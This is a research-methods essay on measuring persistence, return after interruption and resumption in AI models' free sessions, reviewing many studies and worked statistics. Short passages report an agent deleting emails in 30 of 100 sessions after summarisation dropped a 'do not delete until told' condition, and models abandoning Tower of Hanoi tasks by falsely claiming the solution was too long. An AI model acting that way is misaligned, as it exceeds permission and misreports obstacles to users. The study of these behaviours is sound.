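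Software can do most of this automatically. Kozachek and Srivastava labelled each turn with fixed rules that distinguished first readings from re-readings and marked invalid actions. But the rules can't determine purpose. They give the same label to every turn in which the model runs Python, whatever the program is for. A human coder or a checked model judge still has to decide which activity each call served. Researchers should also report the raw count, because a large gap between the two counts is a sign of repetition or trouble with the tools.

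### Free time and the number of topics

The free-time sessions in *AI Revealed Preferences* show why a study needs more than a count of turns or calls. Wang and colleagues ran 20 ten-turn sessions with each of 20 models, in an empty computing environment with a terminal, web search, a tool for opening web pages and the exit tool. In the prompt, they offered the model "some free time" and mentioned that it could signal when it was done. They measured capability with an index that combines scores from several benchmarks, on which the models ranged from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro).

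Across the 20 models, more capable models took more turns per session (correlation 0.66) and made more tool calls (0.65). But they also covered more distinct topics per session (0.56). All three results held when the researchers replaced the capability index with six other indicators, such as release date. This is only modest support, since most of these indicators rank the models similarly.

When the number of turns and the number of topics both rise, the number of turns per topic may rise, fall or stay the same. Suppose a weak model averages 4 turns on 2 topics and a strong one averages 9 turns on 4.5 topics. The strong model's sessions are more than twice as long, but both models spend 2 turns on each topic. If the strong model had covered 6 topics in its 9 turns, it would have spent only 1.5 turns on each, making it less persistent than the weak model, at least on individual topics.

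The correlations don't show which of these happened. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, not how fast one rises with the other, so dividing 0.66 by 0.56 doesn't give the turns per topic. The difference between the two figures isn't informative either, because with 20 models the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 0.31 to 0.85 for turns and 0.16 to 0.80 for topics. To find out, researchers would need to divide each session into activities and measure each one separately.

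Even the turn count is hard to interpret. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3 often got confused by the tools and left early, so part of the correlation reflects skill. Stronger models reached the ten-turn limit more often, so more of their session lengths are censored, and the analysis has to account for that.

The sessions show that models differ in what they choose to do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, including Mandelbrot sets and patterns from Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. A ten-turn session is clear evidence of staying with an activity if the model spends it on one such picture, but not if it reads a series of unrelated news stories.

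### Separating dislike of an activity from dislike of length

A short stay may also mean either that the model has little inclination towards that activity or that it tends to keep everything short. Wang and colleagues ran another experiment that can separate these explanations, although it measured choice rather than persistence.

The experiment used six kinds of task. Three were tedious: converting temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. In each trial the model saw two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other, chose one and then had to do it. For most tasks the pairs ran from 5 against 10 items up to 80 against 160. Metaphors take more words, so those pairs ran from 1 against 2 up to 16 against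 32. Each model completed 30 trials for each pair in each task, or 900 in all, with the order of the two options randomised.

The number of items is a poor basis for comparing the tasks, because eight metaphors take far more text than eight temperatures. The researchers matched by output length instead. For each model and task, they fitted a curve for the probability of choosing the shorter version:

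P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₂T))

Here T is the average number of output tokens, including reasoning, that the shorter version takes. *a* sets the general level of the curve, and *b* sets how much the probability changes each time the length doubles. The gap is the average of the tedious curve minus the average of the creative curve, both taken over the same range of lengths. A positive gap means that the model avoids extra work more often when the work is tedious than when it is creative.

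Suppose 40 temperature conversions and 8 metaphors each take a model 200 tokens, so that choosing the longer version of either task would add about 200 tokens. If the model chose the shorter version 80% of the time for both tasks, a preference for shorter output would be enough to explain its choices. If it chose the shorter version 80% of the time for temperatures but 55% for metaphors, length couldn't explain the gap of 25 percentage points, because the added length is the same for both tasks.

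Most models showed such a gap, and it grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before replying and 0.58 among the nine that did not reason, though with so few models the second figure could easily be chance (p = 0.10). In the models without reasoning, the gap grew mainly because stronger models more often chose the shorter tedious task. Stronger reasoning models did this too, but they also chose the longer creative task more often. This second tendency is better evidence of an inclination towards the activity, because a preference for using fewer tokens would never lead a model to choose to write extra metaphors.

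The researchers acknowledge that they used output tokens to measure effort, and that a model might experience exertion in some more complicated way. Tokens are a fair measure of computation, because a model does a broadly similar amount of computing for each one, but they are less convincing as a measure of effort in any richer sense. Unlike most of the creative tasks, the tedious ones have right and wrong answers, so a model might choose the shorter list because every extra item is another chance to make a mistake. The experiment can therefore show that the kind of activity matters, but boredom is only one possible reason.

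A persistence study can borrow the design by choosing two activities that take a given model about the same number of tokens per step. The model works on each in separate free sessions with an exit tool, and the experimenter compares how long it continues. Because the comparison is within one model, the effects of its wordiness, tokenizer and general tendency to stop largely cancel out. If the model continues for a median of 12 turns with crosswords and 4 with temperature conversion (invented figures), the difference reflects the activities far more than how long the model's responses tend to be.

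### Choosing a summary measure

A session produces a list of turns, each labelled with an activity. Researchers can reduce this list to a single score in several ways.

*Total length* is the number of turns or tokens in the session. The *longest unbroken run* is the largest number of consecutive turns on one activity. The *share on the main activity* is the fraction of all turns spent on the most frequent activity. *Relative length* is the amount the model writes in a free session divided by the amount it typically writes on assigned work.

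In an invented example, Model A spends 10 turns on five activities, with two consecutive turns on each. Model B spends 6 turns on a single activity and then leaves. Model A writes 400 tokens per turn and Model B writes 1,500. On a typical assigned task, Model A writes 4,000 tokens and Model B writes 18,000.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length in turns | 10 | 6 | A |
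| Total length in tokens | 4,000 | 9,000 | B |
| Longest unbroken run | 2 turns | 6 turns | B |
| Share on the main activity | 20% | 100% | B |
| Relative length, whole session | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Relative length, longest run only | 0.2 | 0.5 | B |

Model A is more active in its free time, but Model B is more persistent with the activities it chooses. Model B ranks first in total tokens only because it is wordy, and adjusting the score for assigned work reverses the ranking. Model B scores higher on every measure that covers one activity at a time, and these measures matter most for persistence.

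The longest unbroken run is the best main measure for sessions with an exit option, with total length reported beside it. However, a single stray turn can cut the run in half. If a model works on a puzzle for five turns, checks the date and works on the puzzle for five more, its longest run is 5, though it spent 10 of its 11 turns on the puzzle. The coding rule can prevent this by ignoring one-turn interruptions. The longest run also grows with the length of the session, even if the model switches activities at random. With a 50% chance of switching after each turn, the longest run would average about 3.7 turns in a session of 10 and about 6 in a session of 50. Comparisons between models therefore need the same turn limit, and researchers can also shuffle the order of the turns to see how long a run would arise by chance.

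The share spent on the main activity is a suitable measure when the model has no way to exit the loop. In a study with an exit tool, it should always be reported with another measure, because a model that does one thing for one turn and then leaves scores 100%.

A study that compares different models in tokens needs to use relative length, and there is good reason to think this correction works. Bai and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 tasks they all solved and the 100 they all failed, so high use is a fairly stable trait of a model. But token use also depends on whether the models succeed, and more so for some models than others. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the tasks everyone failed than on those everyone solved, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more. The assigned tasks should therefore be ones that every model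 can complete. They should also use the same files and tools as the free sessions, because the files can affect length. When Kozachek and Srivastava assigned a file summary, models needed an average of 16.1 turns in the folders of public-service records and 25.7 in the nearly empty folder.

Wang and colleagues provide a simple example of such a comparison. Besides the sessions with tools, they had each model write 20 essays on anything it liked. More capable models tended to write longer essays (a correlation of 0.43), but the length of their answers to ordinary questions hardly changed with capability (0.07). If more capable models were simply wordier, their answers should have been longer too. The essay result is weak. With 20 models, it falls just short of the usual standard for significance, and the correlation drops to between 0.13 and 0.40 under the other indicators of capability. Essays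 and answers are also different kinds of writing, so a closer comparison would be between free and assigned essays. The rest of the prompt would need to be as similar as possible, since wording can affect both the length of a reply and the motivation a model reports.

A high relative length can come from a strong inclination to explore or from a search for something to do, so the transcript still needs to be read. In Kozachek and Srivastava's sessions, GPT-4.1 mini finished the assigned summary within a few turns but typically worked in the files for all 50 turns when it was free, which makes its relative length in turns very high. In 62% of its free sessions with the records, it also wrote that it needed an instruction, so it may have spent much of that time looking for a task rather than pursuing one it had chosen.

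## Measuring return after an interruption

A model that works for all 50 turns of a free session may be pursuing a project, or it may just be filling the turns. An interruption can help distinguish the two, because a model that was only filling turns has little reason to return to its old activity afterwards instead of starting a new one. Psychologists have run this kind of test on people since the 1920s.

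### Interrupted tasks in people

Maria Ovsiankina, a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, gave people simple tasks, stopped them partway through and had them do something else. She then recorded whether they went back to the unfinished task without being told to. In the first experiment in her paper *Die Wiederaufnahme unterbrochener Handlungen* (1928), the resumption rate among 28 people was 91%, including cases where they only showed a tendency to go back.

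Lewin thought people return to an interrupted task because their intention to do it creates a tension that outlasts the interruption, according to Prentice's 1944 summary. Ovsiankina also considered boredom and the experimenter's wishes as possible reasons. Nowlis, who used the technique in 1941 to measure strength of motivation, accepted that people might work on the first task for its own sake or for the experimenter's approval. Returning to a task therefore doesn't by itself show interest in it.

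The first meta-analysis of these experiments, Ghibellini and Meier's *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), appeared almost a century later. It pooled 59 publications, of which 38 covered memory for interrupted tasks, 20 covered resumption and one covered both. Across the 21 publications on resumption, with about 3,200 participants, people resumed interrupted tasks 67.00% of the time, or 66.79% without the 1928 study. Psychologists call this tendency to resume the Ovsiankina effect.

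The memory studies followed Bluma Zeigarnik, who reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones. Her result is much better known, but it did not hold up. Ghibellini and Meier found that people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one. So people tend to return to unfinished tasks, but they don't remember them better.

The 67% is only a rough guide. Rates in single publications ran from 36% to 100%, and one study of an online game supplied more than a quarter of all participants. Some experimenters left the room and watched, while others presented new tasks and measured how far people resisted them. Ghibellini and Meier call the pooled rate indicative for these reasons, but they also describe it as well above a chance rate of 50%. That comparison means little, because there is no reason to expect half of people to return to the task by chance.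 Chance would be 10% with ten equally attractive things to do, and might be close to 100% with a single puzzle in an empty room, so a return rate needs a baseline from the same setup.

Pay seems to reduce return to an interrupted task, much as it reduced free-choice time in Deci's experiments. In a study of 40 students that Ghibellini and Meier review, McGraw and Fiala (1982) told some participants beforehand that they would be paid for taking part. Those participants went back to an interrupted jigsaw puzzle less often than the others.

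### A protocol for models

The procedure needs only small changes for a language model. The numbers below are examples.

1. The model begins a free session with a menu of activities, each of which has a clear end. One of them is a crossword with ten clues. The activity has started once the model has answered its first clue.
2. The program interrupts after the fifth answer. It does so between turns, so that no sentence breaks off in the middle.
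3. The program gives the model another task of set length, such as sorting 40 words alphabetically.
4. When the model has finished sorting, the program sends a message such as "That task is complete. You have no assigned task." The menu and the exit option are available again, and the message does not mention the crossword.
5. The session continues for up to 20 turns. The log records whether the model goes back to the crossword, after how many turns, and for how many turns it then stays.

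A menu makes the protocol much easier to run. If the model invents its own project, someone has to decide during the session whether the project has started and whether it is still unfinished. A second model could apply the coding rule as the session runs, but its mistakes would affect when the interruption comes.

The fixed point for the interruption should be a recognizable event in the activity. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, instead used a percentage of run length for agents that carry out tasks on websites. They recorded an uninterrupted run of each task, then replayed it and interrupted at 60% of its length. This works well for assigned tasks, but free sessions vary so much in length that 60% of one run may come after the end of another.

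The inserted task should be dull, unrelated to the first activity and short enough that the earlier text stays in the context window. Ghibellini and Meier cite studies by Lissner (1933) and Henle (1942) in which people returned to an interrupted task less often the more the alternative resembled it. If the first activity is a crossword, sorting words might be too similar, so sorting numbers would be safer.

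The wording of the free choice needs the most care. "Would you like to go back to what you were doing?" is almost a request. "Continue" is ambiguous because it could mean the crossword or more sorting. The program should also shuffle the menu options between sessions.

Researchers also need a rule for what counts as returning to an activity. Answering another crossword clue should count, but mentioning the crossword in a closing remark should not. If the model starts the same crossword again from the first clue, it has returned to the activity but lost its place, so researchers should log restarts separately.

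Whether someone returns to a task and how long they then spend on it are separate results. Reeve and colleagues (1986), another study in the meta-analysis, recorded both while people solved puzzles against a competitor. Telling people they had done well raised both measures, but time spent rose more. People also went on with the puzzles after completing them, which a wish to finish cannot explain. A model that answers the last five clues of a crossword and stops may only be completing a pattern, so opening a second crossword is better evidence of an inclination towards crosswords.

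With a model, unlike with a person, the experimenter can save the transcript at the moment of interruption and continue it many times from that point, with different inserted tasks or none. This removes differences in how the sessions began. However, 60 runs from one saved transcript are evidence about only one crossword, so a study should use many transcripts with a few runs from each.

### The pull of unfinished text

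The main problem with measuring return is that the unfinished work is still in the context. A person has to remember a puzzle or see it on the table to go back to it, whereas a model receives it word for word at every call. In the ordinary writing models train on, the main subject also usually resumes after an aside. If five of ten numbered clues have answers, an answer to the sixth is a likely continuation no matter who wrote the first five. A model could therefore return often without any disposition to persist beyond its general tendency to continue its input.

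An experiment in *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) fits this account. Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without chat training, generated text while a program changed the subject at intervals, either keeping the earlier text in the context or deleting it. The output's average surprise rating was 2.74 when the earlier text was kept, 3.77 when it was deleted, and 1.37 when there were no interruptions. The new subject apparently had less effect while the old text was still there. The experiment rated surprise rather than counting returns, and chat training may change the pattern, so the results are weak evidence of how strong the pull would be in a free session.

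Researchers can vary what the text contains, but they can't solve the problem by deleting it, because they would then be measuring resumption in a new context.

| Condition | What the model sees before the free choice | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted activity | Five clues answered out of ten, then the inserted task | (the main condition) |
| Finished activity | Five clues answered out of five, then the inserted task | Whether it matters that the work is unfinished |
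| Another agent's unfinished work | Five clues out of ten, answered by another agent, then the inserted task | Whether it matters that the model did the work |
| Fresh session | The inserted task only | How often the model picks the activity anyway |
| No inserted task | Five clues answered out of ten, then an empty re-prompt | How often the model would have gone on without an interruption |

In the finished condition, the crossword has only five clues, so the model writes about the same amount before the inserted task as in the interrupted condition. The program should choose the crossword's length at random before the session starts. If the experimenter instead waited for some models to finish ten clues, the finished group would contain only sessions in which the model had already stayed with the crossword for a long time. The menu must also offer another crossword in every condition so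 that a model that has finished can return to the activity.

The control with another agent's work most directly tests whether the unfinished text itself draws the model back. The closest match keeps the answers and their place in the transcript the same and changes only a note about who wrote them. If the model takes up another agent's crossword as often as its own, the unfinished text is enough to explain the return. The model might still be interested in crosswords regardless of who started them, so this control tests the model's attachment to its own work, not its interest in general.

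Fresh sessions are a better baseline for models than for people. People who initially chose the crossword probably like crosswords more than those who didn't, and a fresh group would include both. Sessions with one model all start from the same parameters, so this difference mostly disappears.

The condition without an inserted task provides a baseline for the return rate. If only 65% of uninterrupted sessions reach a sixth clue, a return rate of 60% means that the interruption had almost no lasting effect. *Interrupting the Loop* includes a similar check, a paragraph break with no change of subject, which left the surprise rating almost unchanged at 1.32.

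### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs 60 sessions with one model in each of three conditions (all numbers here are invented). When interrupted during a crossword, the model returns to it in 36 sessions (60%). After finishing a crossword, it opens another in 15 (25%). In fresh sessions, it chooses a crossword in 12 (20%).

The excess over completion is 60% minus 25%, or 35 percentage points. For two independent groups, the standard error of the difference is

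√(0.60 × 0.40 / 60 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 60) ≈ 0.084

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 16.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 18 to 52 points. The excess is clearly above zero, but 20 points and 50 points would both fit the data.

Finished and fresh sessions differ by 5 points, with an interval from about −10 to 20. Having just done a crossword may have made another slightly more attractive, or may have had no effect. Most of the return therefore depends on the crossword being unfinished.

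That result would fit Lewin's theory, but it would also fit the pull of unfinished text, because only the interrupted sessions contain an unfinished crossword. The researcher therefore runs another 60 sessions with another agent's unfinished work. If the model takes it up in 33 of them (55%), the excess for its own work is 5 points, with an interval from about −13 to 23, and the text could explain nearly all of the return. If it does so in 18 (30%), the excess is 30 points, with an interval from about 13 to 47, and whose work it was would make a difference.

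These intervals are valid only if the sessions are independent and the researcher chose the comparisons in advance. They also apply to only one activity. A model might return to crosswords but not to essays, perhaps because numbered clues make the next step obvious, so a study should include several activities with different structures.

### Tests in which the model should return

Most existing tests with interruptions measure whether a model can return to its work when it is supposed to. The closest to the protocol is *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five commercial voice agents that can listen while they speak. A simulated user interrupted each agent while it was reading out a five-item report, and either asked it to pause and later came back, or asked a follow-up question. Each agent had 20 cases of each kind.

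| Agent | Resumed after a pause | Resumed after a question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100% | 90% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 80% | 30% |
| Realtime 2 | 5% | 0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90% | 70% |
| Average | 74% | 49% |

The system prompt told the agents to resume after both pauses and questions, so the rates measure how well they followed an instruction and kept their place. Full restarts counted as failures, as did false claims that the report was already complete. Every agent answered the question successfully, but about half the time the agents didn't return to the report. He and colleagues suggest that a pause makes it clearer that the user wants to hear the rest, while a question gives the agent something new to deal with. With 20 cases, a 10-point gap is only two cases, but all five agents resumed less often after a question than after a pause.

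This matters for a free-return study because the form of the interruption can suggest a return. "Hold on a moment" implies the old activity will continue. An inserted task with no mention of a pause is more neutral. The lower average after a question suggests that such a task would also give lower return rates.

Realtime 2 almost never resumed even though its instructions required it to, so a low rate of free return from the same agent would not be evidence about its inclinations. Researchers should add some sessions in which the final message tells the model to return to its earlier activity. If it usually can't, its free return rate is not worth interpreting.

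*Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill in agents that navigate simulated buildings. After each interruption, the agents received the instruction for the next unfinished task again, so they didn't have to remember or choose it. The effect of repeated interruptions varied. With one set of tasks, success at resuming fell from 53.8% after the first interruption to 38.7% after the second, and with another it rose from 44.0% to 66.0%. Researchers who use several interruptions to study free return shouldn't assume that later returns will resemble the first.

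InterruptBench is further from measuring free return. Its interruptions add to the user's request, correct it or withdraw part of it, and the score is success on the updated request, so an agent that went back to its original goal would often fail. Zou and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also plot the share of runs that have succeeded within a given number of actions after the interruption. The curves rise quickly for about ten actions before levelling off. A similar curve for the share of sessions in which the model has returned by each turn would show whether 20 turns of free choice are enough.

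A model may also fail to return to an earlier activity because that activity no longer influences its output. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models a formatting instruction together with other work, such as arithmetic problems. The added work lowered compliance by 2% to 21%. Compliance fell most, by up to 50%, for instructions that applied at the end of the reply. Stating the instruction more prominently and adding a reminder at the end restored compliance to 90% to 100% in many settings.

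The instruction was in the context the whole time, so the model forgot it without losing the text. In a return study, this kind of forgetting would look exactly like a lack of inclination to return. A reminder would help the model remember but would also suggest what to do, so the experimenter should wait until the free period ends, then ask what the model was doing before the inserted task. A wrong answer suggests that the model lost track of the activity. A correct answer is weaker evidence that it kept track, because the question may have directed it to the earlier text.

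Even people can return to an interrupted task without recalling it. Malerstein (1969), whom Ghibellini and Meier discuss, interrupted patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, during a puzzle. Some went back to the puzzle although they could not recall it. But they had 20 minutes to wait, so they may have picked it up out of boredom.

### Return to conversations on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets only AI agents post, though people can read it. Agents can leave a discussion and come back to it, but nobody there runs controlled interruptions. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed the network's first week, which included about 25,600 agent accounts and 223,316 comments.

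Eziz measures the chance that a comment gets a reply separately from how fast the reply comes. Only 9.42% of comments had a direct reply within five minutes, and 9.82% had one within an hour. The median reply took 4.55 seconds, and 88% of replies arrived within 30 seconds. The same division suits return data, because whether a model goes back and how long it takes are different questions.

Reply rates are weak evidence about persistence because they count replies from any agent, and a comment with no reply does not show that a particular agent abandoned anything. A closer measure is re-entry, the share of a thread's comments that come from accounts that had already commented there. If five accounts leave six comments in a thread, one of the six is a repeat, so re-entry is one sixth, or 0.167. The median on Moltbook was also 0.167, and the mean was 0.195. Of the 162,430 pairs of accounts in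 which at least one had replied to the other within a thread, only about 1% had replied in both directions.

For comparison, Eziz applied the same measures to six Reddit forums, mostly about programming and AI, over nearly the same days. On those forums, 36.2% of comments received a reply, and the median reply took about 39 minutes. Eziz also matched 813 pairs of threads from the two sites by topic, hour of posting and early activity. In these pairs, re-entry was 0.040 lower on Moltbook, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.054.

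This gap is small, and thread length may explain some of it. The first comment in a thread cannot be a re-entry, so short threads tend to score lower. The matched Moltbook threads had on average 7.7 fewer comments than the Reddit ones. The pairs also covered only 2.3% of Moltbook threads. Eziz treats the comparison as background and warns that which platform shows more re-entry can depend on which threads are compared.

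The archive has no comments for a 41.7-hour period, although agents kept posting. This gap probably had little effect on the main result, since the data from after it give nearly the same reply rate (9.71%) and the same median time.

The platform's effects are much harder to rule out. Its ranking may have hidden older threads, and moderation may have limited how often agents could comment. Programs may also have run the agents in batches, so that an agent read and answered several comments at once and was then inactive for hours. Commentators had described a routine of checking in about every four hours, but Eziz found only a very weak four-hour rhythm, which does not rule out irregular schedules. Some agents may have been acting on their owners' instructions.

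The speed of the replies suggests that schedules mattered. An agent that answers within five seconds was probably already running when the comment appeared, so most of these replies are not returns after an absence. The silence is just as ambiguous, because an agent can return to a thread only if its program calls it again and shows it the thread. Every session in the interruption protocol includes that opportunity, so the experimenter knows how many times the model could have returned, but that number is unknown on Moltbook.

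## Measuring resumption in a new context

A model in a new session can resume its project where it stopped only if the program shows it some of the earlier work. The same is true of an agent that has left a thread on Moltbook. In a log, two other kinds of continuity look much like this resumption.

### Three kinds of continuity

*Repeated choice* happens when a model chooses the same theme in fresh sessions that share no text. *Resumption from notes* happens when a new session starts with notes or files from an earlier one, and the model takes up the work they describe. *Continuation after trimming* happens when a long session continues after the program has cut or summarised its older text.

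| Kind of continuity | What the model can see of the earlier work | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated choice | Nothing | Which activities the model tends to choose |
| Resumption from notes | Notes, files or both | That the notes are usable, and that the model takes up unfinished work it finds |
| Continuation after trimming | The latest turns or a summary | That the remaining text is enough to keep the activity going |

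Suppose a model spends a free session inventing a chess variant and stops before writing a castling rule. If it also invents a chess variant in a fresh session with an empty folder, that is repeated choice. If it opens the old rules file in a new session and adds the castling rule, that is resumption. If the program summarises the first half of a long session and the model then writes the castling rule, that is continuation after trimming, and the model may never have had the chance to drop the game.

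Szeider's ten-cycle runs are none of these, since his program carried the whole history into every cycle.

### How often fresh sessions agree

Repeated choice needs a baseline, because sessions often agree by chance. Suppose fresh sessions are independent and choose among several activities with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. The probability that two sessions both choose activity 1 is p₁ × p₁, and the same holds for each of the others, so the probability that they agree on some activity is

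p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If a model chooses among four activities with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, two sessions with no memory would choose the same one with probability 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. Three sessions would all agree about 23% of the time.

A researcher can estimate this figure by running fresh sessions and counting the pairs with the same activity. If 50 sessions split 30, 10, 5 and 5 among four activities, 500 of the 1,225 possible pairs match, or 41%. Adding the squares of the observed shares gives a slightly higher figure, 42%, because it also compares each session with itself.

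The baseline depends on how broad the categories are. If a coder merged the three less common activities into one, agreement would rise from 42% to 52% without any change in what the model did. The baseline and the main test therefore need the same coding rule.

The average is too coarse a baseline for a resumption test. If the earlier session was on the activity with a probability of 0.6, a new session without notes will choose it again 60% of the time, compared with only 10% for an activity with a probability of 0.1. A resumption rate of 70% would be barely above the baseline for the popular activity and far above it for the rare one. Researchers should therefore test resumption with activities the model rarely chooses. They can also look for details that a session could only get from the notes, such as an odd name for a chess piece.

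### Restarted coding agents

In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) put coding agents on a clean computer and told them only to decide for themselves what to do. Across many restarts, each with a new machine and a blank context, Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, though in varying programming languages, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app.

These agents could not have remembered anything, and heavily lopsided probabilities are enough to explain the result. If a model chose one project 95% of the time, all ten fresh sessions would choose it about 60% of the time. Ou similarly reads the pattern as a default that training has left in each model. The result also fits the free-time sessions in *AI Revealed Preferences*, where Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make Game of Life patterns too.

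The report is an informal essay that gives no count of the restarts. Ou points out that the temperature was not controlled, that all the runs used one type of environment, and that a computer with a terminal strongly suggests writing code. The agents had no real way to choose any other activity.

Ou's experiment also included resumption from files. Within a run, the agent restarted 42 times, and each time it set itself a new goal based on what the previous round had left behind. Claude kept extending its Game of Life simulator until the code filled a single file tens of thousands of lines long. The file's growth is evidence of resumption, but the choice of theme isn't, because Claude also built the Game of Life close to 100% of the time on empty machines.

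Ou also gave some of the Claude runs a guideline to spend about 80% of their effort consolidating existing work and 20% exploring. These runs moved on to more advanced versions of the same kind of simulation, while the runs without the guideline added one shallow feature after another. Both groups stayed on the subject, so recording only whether each round resumed the project would not have shown the difference.

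### An agent that set its own tasks

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) shows how an agent without notes on its earlier work can end up choosing a task again instead of resuming one. Its agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and could list, read and write files. A buffer held all the messages of the current run and was empty at the start of the next. Only a memory file lasted from run to run, and the agent decided what to write in it. When a run began without a user's request, the program prompted the agent to propose a task in light of that file.

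Left alone for several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. The researchers note that such exercises are common in training data.

Some repetition came instead from gaps in the agent's notes, and fuller notes led to more varied tasks. For example, the agent sometimes saved a result without saying what the task was. Similarly, when a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choice in the next run but did not save the advice, so the effect soon wore off.

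The study is qualitative and gives no repetition rates. But better notes made the tasks more varied, so the version with the worst memory would probably have scored highest on a count of recurring themes. Resumption requires that the earlier task was unfinished and that the new session starts from its last completed step, and writing a second palindrome checker from scratch meets neither condition.

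### What truncation and summaries remove

A long session can lose its earlier text while it is still running. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) distinguishes truncation, which discards earlier interactions, from compaction, which replaces them with a shorter version, usually written by a model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that in either case the lost text can be recovered only if the program has stored it elsewhere.

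Truncation can remove an activity from the context completely. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a user's instruction at the start of sessions about 100,000 tokens long, then kept only the five most recent turns. Almost none of the instructions survived. When the researchers repeated the test on real coding sessions, 17.5% survived, because some agents had restated the instruction while working. A free project could survive in the same way if the model often writes down what it is doing. A model that frequently mentions its plans may therefore look more persistent than one that works without comment.

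Summaries tend to keep the goal but lose the conditions attached to it. In one experiment, researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the condition. An observer who saw only the later part of such a session might think the agent was persisting with its task, although deleting emails had never been the task.

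In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in long programming tasks. One benchmark had three rules against cheating. The first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each new summary drew on earlier ones that had already lost rules. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requirements about what to build but about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone.

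This is a serious problem for free sessions. "You have no assigned task" and "you may stop at any time" don't specify what to build, so a summary is likely to omit them. The summary may still contain "next step: finish the simulation". A model that reads only that summary has no evidence that the simulation was its own idea, and may complete it as if a user had asked for it. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens, but the standard software makes it likely. According to Salle and colleagues, the usual method places the summary in a fresh context with the system prompt and an instruction to continue. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. It adds that after compaction, the agent cannot distinguish its own earlier plan from an established fact.

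The program should restore the full opening prompt after every compaction, including the description of the exit option, and leave out the instruction to continue. Researchers should also save each summary and record whether it proposes a next step. They could compare summaries that list next steps with summaries that describe only what exists so far. If the model drops its project much more often after the descriptive summaries, the lists of next steps accounted for much of its persistence.

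Files protect some activities from compaction better than others. In Salle and colleagues' tests, the timing of compaction made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, probably because most of their progress was on disk, where they could reread it. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one benchmark, so this protection also depends on the model. A program written in a free session is also on disk, while a line of philosophical thought may exist only in the conversation. If a model continues with programs more often than with philosophy after compaction, the researcher should check whether it still does so when it has to save its philosophical work to a file.

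### Stopping as the window fills

The limit can also affect a session before the program removes anything. Some models wrap up their work early when they are, or appear to be, near the end of the context window. Researchers call this "context anxiety", although the evidence is about behaviour, not feelings.

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) studied a related pattern with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. All their puzzles fitted well within the models' limits, but in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, the model gave up and claimed that the solution would be too long. The share was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models that made this claim overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%.

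The behaviour changes from one model to the next. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended long programming tasks too early, and that summarising the earlier context did not solve the problem. Its engineers had to clear the context and start a new agent with a handoff file. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending tasks early, and they removed the resets.

A direct warning can still end a session. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a tool for summarising their own history and warned them when the context was nearly full. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by giving its final answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarised their history and carried on. The tasks were assigned questions about documents, so answering was a reasonable way to finish, but in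 a free session the same response would look like a loss of interest.

The wording of the prompt also affected when the model summarised. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and an instruction to consider summarising only once the context was 85% full, Kimi K3 typically waited until 84%. Without the instruction, it first summarised at 29%. When a model manages its own context, the instructions for doing so are part of the setup and belong in the published prompt.

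Researchers can check for an effect of the limit by running the same free session with two window sizes. Suppose the median session ends after 50,000 tokens when the limit is 64,000. If it ends after about 200,000 when the limit is 256,000, the model is probably responding to the limit. If it still ends after about 50,000, the limit is unlikely to be the cause. Both versions should have the same usage indicator or none, and researchers should record how full the window was at each exit.

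### Swapping the notes

As with return after an interruption, a model that resumes a project may have some attachment to it or may take up any unfinished work in front of it. Swapping the notes can help separate these explanations. The basic test has three conditions, because missing notes have no author:

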